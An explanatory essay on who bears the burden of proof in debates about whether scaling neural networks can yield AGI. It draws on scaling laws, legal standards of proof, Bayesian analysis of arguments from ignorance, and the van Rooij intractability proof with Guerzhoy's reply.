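# The burden of proof in debates about whether scaling can produce artificial general intelligence

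## The claims in dispute and what is not understood

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. The best-known route to AGI is scaling, which means training neural networks with more computation, data and parameters while keeping the method much the same. No one yet knows whether scaling can produce AGI. People also disagree about which side has the burden of proof, meaning which side must give the other sufficient reasons for its claim.

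No one has shown that larger networks must fall short of general intelligence, and no one has a theory of intelligence which implies that they will reach it. Some people conclude from the lack of a disproof that scaling will work. Others conclude that it won't, since no one knows what intelligence is. Few writers put either inference so baldly, but similar arguments are in print. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) staged a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. After listing what the models of the day could do, Believer asks why anyone should expect "some stubborn limit only between mediocre reasoning and advanced reasoning". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of disagreements about AI's future, finds the opposite inference in the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn. On its account, the two argued in the 1980s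 that "intelligence" and "consciousness" were so poorly theorised that any attempt to build them from scratch would fail.

Both inferences draw a conclusion about what machines will do from a gap in what people know, and both are vague about what exactly is supposed to work or fail.

### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in it are its parameters, and large networks have many billions of them. A computer sets the parameters during training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output was from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times.

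A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer, reason and act. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Even the best possible predictor would have some loss, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what comes next.

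### What a scaling law predicts

When researchers train the same kind of network at a range of sizes, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula they fit to that curve. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the computation (or the number of parameters, or the amount of data), $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the distance to the floor by the same fraction, $10^{-\alpha}$. For language models $\alpha$ is small, so that fraction is not far below one, and reducing the loss substantially takes a large increase in $C$.

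Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. They left out the floor, though they noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero, and their exponent for computation was about 0.05: ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and put the floor in:

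$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes roughly 100 times the computation and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81, which is half as far above 1.69.

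A loss of 1.94 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing among seven equally likely options. At a loss of 1.81 the number of options is about six, and at the floor it is about five and a half. No one can tell from these figures whether the larger model could find the mistake in a proof or run a project for a month, because the formula relates sizes only to prediction error, not to abilities.

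Researchers have tried to link loss to task performance by plotting one against the other, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and acknowledge that better measurement may remove some of these irregularities.

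The sudden rises attracted the most attention. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. That conclusion looks too strong, at least for some cases. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined four tasks thought to show emergence, using many more models, and found steep but smooth S-shaped curves where a few data points had suggested jumps. Data from models scoring barely above chance were often enough to forecast where the steep part would begin.

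Loss may also matter more than the 39% suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding that models with equal loss, trained on the same data, have equal abilities, whatever their size or architecture. If that holds generally, loss determines a model's abilities for a given body of data. But there is no table for converting loss into abilities, and people still mostly learn what abilities a given loss brings by training the model and testing it.

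Even the prediction of loss depends on certain conditions. The same 2026 paper reports that the law could not be seen in small models when the experimenters tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and became accurate only when they tried 256. Zhao describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities" that hold within a family of comparable experiments, and warns that a trend line can stay accurate over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good data.

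### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling current kinds of neural network is enough, or nearly enough, to reach AGI. This is a much stronger claim than any scaling law. Its best-known sources are two essays, one published before the measurements of Kaplan and colleagues and one after.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Massive search won at chess in 1997, search combined with learning won at Go some 20 years later, and statistical learning displaced hand-made rules in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton held that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the means of discovering them. He did not argue that any existing network design was sufficient.

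In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as support for a "radical theory" that intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules, given enough scale and varied experience. Gwern granted that the theory was "difficult to prove in advance", and also asked the question that the scaling laws left open, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

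### Strict and broad scaling

"Scaling" has since acquired two meanings. In the strict sense, it means the same architecture and training method, only larger. In the broad sense, it also includes new training methods that turn more computation into better performance. The main example is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can substantially shift task performance with no change in pretraining computation.

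Reinforcement learning has its own curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the share of tasks solved, $R$, as an S-shape:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

On the reinforcement learning curve, performance starts at $R_0$, reaches half of its eventual gain when computation equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, and levels off at a ceiling $A$; $B$ sets the steepness. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolations up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics and more variable in coding and planning. Pretraining predictions have extended much further. Believer, in Patel's debate, cites OpenAI's statement that it predicted the performance of GPT-4 from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Someone who cites "the scaling laws" to support claims about reinforcement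 learning is therefore relying on evidence from pretraining, which follows a different curve.

Developers can also spend more computation when the model answers. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 1% and $K$ is 100, that chance is about 63%. Zhao points out that this gain depends heavily on the assumptions, because more attempts do not help if they share a mistake, and something has to recognise the right answer.

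A person who denies that strict scaling will produce AGI and a person who affirms that broad scaling will produce it can both be right. The broad version is easier to defend, but if every successful new method counts as scaling, the hypothesis predicts little more than that AI research will eventually succeed.

### Four claims

Arguments about scaling often slide between four claims of rising strength:

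1. Some machine could have general intelligence.
2. Learning from data could produce such a machine.
3. Scaling present networks could produce one.
4. Scaling will do so by a stated date.

Each claim implies those above it, so evidence for one claim also supports the claims above it but not those below.

A common argument is that the brain is a physical system, so a machine could in principle do what a brain does. If the argument is sound, it establishes the first claim but leaves the second open. A machine that copied a brain in detail, or that engineers designed part by part, would satisfy the first claim without any training on data.

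Sutton's history is good evidence for the second claim but much weaker evidence for the third. In speech recognition, the hidden Markov model was the winning statistical method of the 1970s, and deep learning later pushed the field further in the same direction. General learning methods kept winning, but the particular method changed. A reader in 1985 who took the record to favour scaling up hidden Markov models would have been right to bet on learning but wrong about which learning method to scale.

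The fourth claim follows from the third only if there is enough computation and data. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, shrinking the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor of the curve to a quarter of its size would take about 10,000 times as much computation, with 100 times as much data. In Patel's debate, Skeptic estimates that the available data falls short by a factor of 100,000 for a model able to write a scientific paper. Believer replies that if present methods needed only a bigger internet to produce a human-level mind, that would itself be astonishing. This reply defends the third claim but not the fourth. In 2023, Patel himself thought that a model at the floor of the curve would be able to automate most cognitive labour, but that reaching the floor might still prove intractable.

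Objections also differ in how many of the four claims they would refute. A successful argument that only living things can be intelligent would refute all four, while a missed deadline refutes only the forecast for that date.

Published probabilities can also refer to different claims. In 2023, Patel gave a 70% probability to reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware. This is the fourth claim, with scaling in the broad sense. Someone who gives a 20% probability to strict scaling ever being enough may not disagree with Patel's estimate at all.

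### In what sense no one understands intelligence

Researchers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs and how training changes its parameters. But they have no accepted theory that would let them predict from a network's design, data and amount of computation whether it will be generally intelligent, the way a structural engineer can calculate from drawings whether a bridge will carry a given load.

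Zhao sets out one partial theory of why loss might follow a power law. Suppose that text contains many patterns of decreasing importance and that training picks up the important ones first. If the error left after learning $m$ patterns shrinks as $m^{-r}$, and the number of patterns learned grows as $n^{\gamma}$ with resources $n$, then the error above the floor falls as $n^{-r\gamma}$, which is a power law. Zhao presents this as a possible mechanism, not as a theorem about language models. Even if it is correct, it does not settle the central question of whether the patterns still unlearned are trivia about obscure names or include the reasoning that separates present models from AGI, since both would appear as the same small remaining loss.

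Neither side has a theory for deriving from a system's design whether scaling will produce artificial general intelligence, and deriving failure would require the same kind of theory as deriving success.

### The camps in December 2026

Fisher and Severini divide the wider debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics dispute the rate of progress, and strong skeptics distrust all long-range technological forecasts. The positions on scaling itself are slightly different. Some people expect present methods, broadly understood, to reach AGI within a few years, and others expect this to take decades. A third group thinks these methods lack a necessary ingredient, and a few people deny that machines can be intelligent at all.

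The leading models of December 2026 can prove open problems in mathematics, carry out long programming tasks and speed up AI research, and forecasts have shortened as models have improved. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he had put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50%, and Ege Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The camps overlap, as Patel (2026) still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning capabilities, that this limits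 their productivity, and that a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work.

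## What a burden of proof is, and when a missing proof is evidence

The idea that one side has to prove its case comes from the law. A court must give a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so it needs a rule for when neither side has shown much. Debates about scaling have no judge and no deadline, so a legal rule may not belong in them.

### Burden, presumption and standard in court

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof. If it doesn't give sufficient reasons to convict, the defendant goes free without having to prove anything. This burden comes with a presumption that the defendant is innocent, and the standard of proof sets how strong the reasons against that presumption must be.

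In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) set out the three main standards of proof in US law. In an ordinary dispute about money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a stronger case than the other side's. Allegations of fraud often require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Burger explained the differences by how each standard divides the risk of a mistake. Under the preponderance standard, the two parties share it about equally. In criminal cases, society takes on almost all of it, because it would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one.

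The case concerned Frank Addington, whom Texas wanted to confine indefinitely in a mental hospital. The Supreme Court found a preponderance of the evidence too weak a standard, given what Addington stood to lose. It found proof beyond a reasonable doubt too strict, because psychiatrists can seldom be that sure of a diagnosis, so it chose the middle standard. The choice depended partly on how much harm an error would do and partly on what anyone could prove.

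The same evidence can meet one standard of proof and fail another. A New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not exclude reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but noted that state law required only a preponderance of the evidence for juveniles. In *In re Winship* (Justice Brennan, 1970), the Supreme Court reversed the finding and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Two people who disagree about whether the case for scaling is "proved" may likewise agree on all the evidence and differ only in how much proof they demand.

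Part of a burden can also pass from one party to the other. Lawyers separate the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the court and stays with the same party throughout, from the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence on a particular point. Under a US federal rule of evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (1975), a presumption moves only the burden of production. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) gives the example of a person who disappeared more than seven years ago and hasn't been heard of since. A court may presume that this person is dead, and the other side then has to bring evidence that the person is alive.

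*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes a third kind, the tactical burden. A party has this burden when it will lose on an issue unless it says more, even though no rule requires it to speak. Public debates have no such rules, so most burdens that "shift" in them are probably tactical.

### Presumptions outside the courtroom

Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836) applied presumption and burden of proof to argument in general. It defined a presumption in favour of a claim as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. This is different from a "preponderance of probability". Courts, for example, presume prisoners innocent without supposing that most of them are.

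Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress. They may be strong enough to hold the walls and still lose if they march out to fight in the open. A person who faces an unsupported accusation should therefore deny it and ask for proof. If they try to prove their innocence instead, their evidence may be weak, and the audience may forget that the accuser offered none.

Whately held that there is a presumption in favour of existing institutions and another against any "paradox", his term for an opinion contrary to the prevailing one. Presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction, for example, faces the presumption against change, but can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show why it is necessary.

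On Whately's terms, both sides of the debate about scaling can claim the presumption. Doubters can say that no machine has yet matched people across most cognitive tasks, and believers can say that larger networks have kept improving. Each side can then ask the other to justify expecting a change. Whately offers little help in choosing between them. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, point out that he left it to common sense to say where a presumption lies and which of two is stronger. They also recount Alfred Sidgwick's objection, made in 1884, that rules of presumption need an authority behind them, as in a court, and everyday argument has none. Without one, Sidgwick thought, a presumption for established beliefs may be no more than an appeal to popularity.

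One of Whately's own examples supports Sidgwick. Whately wrote that the first Christians had the burden of proof, but that once Christianity was established, the burden passed to those who rejected it. A view can gain followers without gaining evidence, so this kind of presumption is a poor guide to how probable the view is.

Walton derives burdens from the kind of conversation people are having. In what Walton calls a dispute, two participants hold contradictory theses, and each has a burden. In a weaker kind of disagreement, one participant has a thesis and the other only doubts it, so the whole burden falls on the one with the thesis. These are global burdens, which last for the whole conversation. Local burdens attach to single moves. In Patel's staged debate, Skeptic takes on a local burden by estimating how far the available data falls short, and would have to support that estimate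 even if Believer had the whole burden on the main question.

### Whoever asserts must prove

Walton quotes a maxim that legal scholars use to explain why the prosecution has the burden of proof: "He who asserts must prove." The maxim has many exceptions, even in law. A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it. In some US states, an injured plaintiff must show that they were not negligent, while in England and other states the defendant must show that the plaintiff was.

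A common variant puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject it for two reasons. First, any positive claim can be logically restated as a negative one, and vice versa. Second, the burden sometimes clearly falls on the person who denies a claim. For example, historians no longer have to prove that the Nazis used Zyklon B in the camps, and a person who denies it has to overturn everything historians have established.

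"Scaling can produce AGI" means that at least one network within reach of scaling would be generally intelligent, while "scaling cannot produce AGI" means that every such network would fall short, including all those that nobody has built. The second claim is an assertion about a very large number of machines, so by the maxim itself, a person who makes it has a burden of proof, even though it is phrased as a negative.

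A person who says only "you haven't convinced me" has not claimed that scaling will fail. Doubters often slide from doubt to that claim, perhaps because both sound like scepticism. When they do, they take on a burden of proof, like troops leaving a fortress in Whately's image. Believers can make the reverse mistake by treating every doubter as if they had promised to prove that scaling cannot work.

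The maxim has some basis. If scaling works, its supporters could one day prove it by building artificial general intelligence, whereas no number of failed networks would strictly prove that all larger ones must fail. It therefore seems fair to ask the supporters for a demonstration. But this only shows that their evidence would be easier to produce. A claim doesn't become more probable because it is hard to prove, and someone who can't prove that scaling must fail can always be less sure that it will.

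Doubters who assert nothing still have some obligations. *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013) separates the burden a person has in a dialogue from an "attitudinal" burden, the requirement to have sufficient evidence for what one believes. Someone who never argues about AI but privately gives scaling a 2% chance doesn't have to prove anything to anyone, but they still need grounds for believing 2% rather than 20%.

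Pigliucci and Boudry replace the maxim with an account based on probability. On their view, an evidential burden lies on the side whose claim has the lower prior probability, and that prior should come from the consensus of relevant experts rather than personal taste. For example, astronomers think it extremely unlikely that aliens have crossed interstellar space to visit the Earth, so people who believe in alien visits have the burden. Pigliucci and Boudry also describe a prudential burden, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

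This account explains why burdens change as evidence accumulates. Pigliucci and Boudry note that climate scientists once had to show that people were warming the planet, and that their opponents now have to show the opposite. The account is less useful where experts are divided, as they are about scaling. In that case, saying "the burden is on you" amounts to saying "I think your claim is improbable", which is what the other person disputes.

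### Deciding and adjusting belief

In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford raised a more basic objection, which *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* summarises and tries to answer. They complained of a "hasty transference" of legal concepts to ordinary argument. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold and a rule for what happens below it. People in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something, which doesn't require a threshold. Someone whose confidence that scaling can produce AGI falls from 50% to 35% has neither accepted nor rejected the claim, and doesn't have to do either.

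In reply, the 2010 paper argues that legal and everyday argument share a structure, using an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only if convinced that the investment is profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money, which is what B wants, so A bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion even though no court is involved.

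The example shows that burdens exist outside the law, but it doesn't really answer Hahn and Oaksford, because M has a decision to make. A has the burden only because the money stays where it is if M is in doubt. If M merely wanted to know how likely a profit was, doubt would favour neither side.

Walton describes a contest that comes closer to what Hahn and Oaksford have in mind. On a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, the audience voted before and after hearing two speakers. The speaker who gained the most support won, so someone with an unpopular thesis could win without persuading a majority. This seems the better model for a question like whether scaling can produce AGI. It requires a way to work out how much a piece of evidence, and in particular the absence of a proof, should change someone's opinion.

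### When ignorance is evidence

Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. Their standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But people accept many arguments that look similar, such as "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects." In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, and that stronger ones, such as the drug argument, can have the same structure.

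They measured strength with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after seeing some evidence. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, restate the analysis with the drug. Let $h$ be the prior probability that the drug is toxic. Let $n$ be the sensitivity of the test, meaning the probability that it detects a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Let $l$ be its selectivity, the probability that it detects nothing if the drug is safe. After a test that detects nothing, the probability that the drug is safe is

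$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{l\,(1-h)}{l\,(1-h) + (1-n)\,h}$$

Suppose that $h$ is 50%, $n$ is 70% and $l$ is 90%. A test that finds no toxic effect raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to 75%. A test that finds one raises the probability that the drug is toxic from 50% to about 88%. The positive result is stronger evidence here. Hahn and colleagues show that, with a prior of 50%, this is always true when selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 100%. Many clinical and psychological tests meet that condition, which may be why people tend to distrust negative evidence. With some other numbers, the negative result is stronger.

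Hahn and Oaksford (2006) explain in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that the ghost argument fails because nobody has a test likely to detect ghosts and most people already thought ghosts improbable.

Some authors say instead that the ghost argument fails because the speaker has shifted the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this names the weakness without explaining it. If a lack of disproof can sometimes be a good reason to believe a claim, someone who cites it has tried to meet the burden, and a critic still has to explain why it is a bad reason in this case.

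The same analysis applies to the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the slogan is false under three conditions: the person isn't already certain of the claim, they take everything they know into account, and the evidence they looked for would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Trackless snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited. It isn't evidence if a friend staying there covers up all bear tracks, since the snow would look the same either way. It also isn't evidence for someone who never looked outside.

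Stephens adds that these conditions determine only the direction in which belief should move, not how far. Pigliucci and Boudry use fossils as an example of a case where it should move very little. Few animals leave fossils, so a biologist would expect gaps in the record even if evolution were true, and the gaps are very weak evidence against it.

### How people judge negative evidence

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Oaksford and Hahn had already found in a 2004 experiment that people gave more weight to 50 tests than to one, were more convinced by positive arguments than by negative ones, and took account of a listener's earlier opinion. That experiment covered only two topics, and the new study covered others.

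In the first of its two experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another. The topics were the privatisation of public transport, cloning, international environmental laws, and how children acquire language. The experimenters varied whether the argument was positive or negative, whether its source was reliable (in the transport dialogue, a research body or passers-by in a television street interview), and whether the listener was already "fairly convinced" or only "sort of believed" the conclusion. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

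For these readers, all three factors had a statistically significant effect, but the reliability of the source had by far the largest. Reliable sources scored 5.58 on average and unreliable ones 3.21. Positive arguments scored 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while a stronger prior belief raised the average only from 4.32 to 4.47.

The second experiment is closer to the dispute about scaling. It concerned arguments that draw a positive conclusion from the lack of a denial, like the one about ghosts or "nobody has proved that scaling can't work, so it can". Hahn and colleagues use the example of a staff picnic to explain why such arguments are sometimes good. The organiser says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. This is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it becomes stronger evidence as more people reply, and it shows that he is coming once everyone has. Hahn and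 colleagues call the completeness of a source of information "epistemic closure".

Seventy-two undergraduates received arguments about a book in a library catalogue, a stop in a train timetable, a procedure in hospital notes, and a secret treaty in newspaper archives. Each participant saw one of four versions of each topic: the source affirmed the conclusion, failed to deny it, denied it, or failed to affirm it.

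Arguments from a missing denial averaged 3.36 out of 10. Hahn and colleagues report that this was significantly above zero, but that is a weak test because ratings couldn't go below zero. The library result is more informative. Participants rated "the catalogue doesn't say the book is absent, so it's there" at 6.16 and "the catalogue doesn't say the book is there, so it's absent" at 4.0, so the missing denial, which resembles the ghost argument, was the stronger form. The two forms didn't differ significantly for the treaty, and the missing denial was weaker on the other two topics.

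The students' ratings varied with the source, and they show that people don't reject these arguments merely for their form. How people ought to reason depends on the mathematics, not on these ratings. The list of known theorems about neural networks is far less complete than a library catalogue, so the absence of a theorem from it should count for much less.

### The missing proof and the missing theory

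How much less depends on one number. Let $s$ be the probability that researchers would have found a proof by now, if scaling really cannot produce AGI. If scaling can produce AGI, there is no correct proof to find, and the absence of one is certain. Let $p$ be the prior probability that scaling can. Then

$$P(\text{can}\mid\text{no proof}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)}$$

Suppose a person starts with a 50% probability that scaling can work. If the search for a proof that it can't had little chance of success, $s$ might be 5%. The lack of a proof was then certain if scaling can work, and had a probability of 95% if it can't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which raises the person's probability to about 51%. If $s$ is 80% instead, the lack of a proof had a probability of only 20% if scaling can't work. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and the person's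 probability rises to about 83%.

| Chance that researchers would have found a proof, if scaling cannot work | Likelihood ratio | Probability that scaling can work, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 5 | 83% | 56% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% | 83% |

These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured $s$. It is the product of the chance that a proof exists if scaling can't work and the chance that researchers would have found that proof if it exists. Scaling might fail for reasons that no theorem captures. For instance, training might never arrive at the right parameters, even though nothing in mathematics forbids it. If the chance that a proof exists is 25%, and the chance of having found it is 20%, then $s$ is 5%. For $s$ to reach 80%, both chances would have to be at least 80%. A low $s$ looks much more plausible,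 because chances that high would require a precise statement of what "cannot" means here, good reason to think that statement can be proved, and a long, serious search by capable people.

People can also accept a wrong proof, and some researchers have published arguments that they present as impossibility proofs. The possibility of such a mistake makes the lack of an accepted proof slightly less informative. If there were a 2% chance that experts would accept a mistaken proof even though scaling can work, the first calculation would give 50.8% instead of 51.3%.

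The same reasoning applies to the lack of a theory showing that scaling is enough. Let $t$ be the probability that researchers would have found such a theory by now if scaling can produce AGI. With a prior of 50%, the lack of a theory lowers the probability that scaling can produce AGI to about 49% if $t$ is 5%, and to about 17% if $t$ is 80%. A doubter who treats the lack of a theory as strong evidence must therefore believe that researchers would probably have found one by now if scaling works.

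Since both gaps exist, a consistent person has to count both. The odds that scaling can work are the probability that it can divided by the probability that it can't, and the two gaps together change them as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-t}{1-s}$$

If the two searches were equally likely to succeed, the person should stay where they started. But an impossibility proof may be easier to find, because it could rest on one large class of tasks that networks can't learn, while a proof of success would have to cover most of what people can do. If $s$ is 10% and $t$ is 2%, a person who started at 50% should move to about 52%. To justify a much larger shift in either direction, someone would have to argue that one of the searches had been very likely to succeed.

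## Attempts to prove that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence

A sound proof that machine learning can't produce artificial general intelligence would settle the debate, whoever had the burden of proof. Some researchers say they have one. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists offers a theorem about computing time, and two other writers argue from the mathematics of complex systems such as living organisms.

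### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to show that building a human-like AI by learning from data is "possible in principle but provably infeasible". The publicity was less careful, with ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quoting van Rooij, the lead author, as calling AGI with human-level cognition simply "impossible".

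"Infeasible" here means what complexity theorists call intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and intractable otherwise. For an input of 100 bits, $n^3$ is a million steps, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

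The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Ingenia can draw as many examples as they like from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. The situation might be a question and the behaviour an answer. Van Rooij and colleagues make Ingenia's conditions as favourable as they can. The data contain no errors or bias, an adequate program is certain to exist, and Ingenia may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet.

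The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$P(\text{acceptable behaviour}) \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that, in a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the program does something that a person might do there. The number $c$ is the share of all possible behaviours that meet this standard, which is also the chance of hitting one by picking at random. The program has to beat $c$ by a margin of $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. A slight edge over random guessing is therefore enough. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its probability of success $\delta(n)$ also shrinks no faster than this.

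Van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is intractable. A player can draw samples, each made up of a string of $n$ bits and one further bit. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ always predicts the further bit correctly, or no program of that length predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the player has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and complexity theorists widely believe that no such methods exist.

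Suppose now that someone had a fast method $M$ for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on the puzzle as follows:

1. Give $M$ samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and set $K$ equal to $k$.
2. Test the program that $M$ returns on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

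If a perfect program exists, repeated runs of $M$ will eventually return a program that beats chance. If each run succeeds 1% of the time, for example, the probability that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%. 10,000 test samples are plenty to distinguish a score of 55% from 50%. If no program of length $k$ beats chance, $M$ can't return one. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that $M$ can't exist.

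Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations, and that people who find it human-like haven't tested it critically enough. If their argument is right, it refutes the claim that learning from data could produce a generally intelligent machine, along with the scaling hypothesis and every forecast based on it. It doesn't challenge the claim that some machine could be generally intelligent, since they grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation.

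### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) thinks the proof fails when it applies $M$ to the puzzle. He observes that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ has two meanings. In the description of Ingenia's task, it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. $M$ was supposed to be good at learning what people do, which doesn't imply that it would do well on the bit strings of an arbitrary puzzle, just as a method for learning chess from recorded games may be no use for breaking codes.

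The proof works if AI-by-Learning requires success on every such distribution, and an appendix to the original paper states the requirement in that form. In that case, however, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program could compute. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since the 1980s. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner who sees only inputs and outputs has no feasible way to recover the rule. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like a hash function, and it has a lot of structure that a learner could use. A distribution of human chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess.

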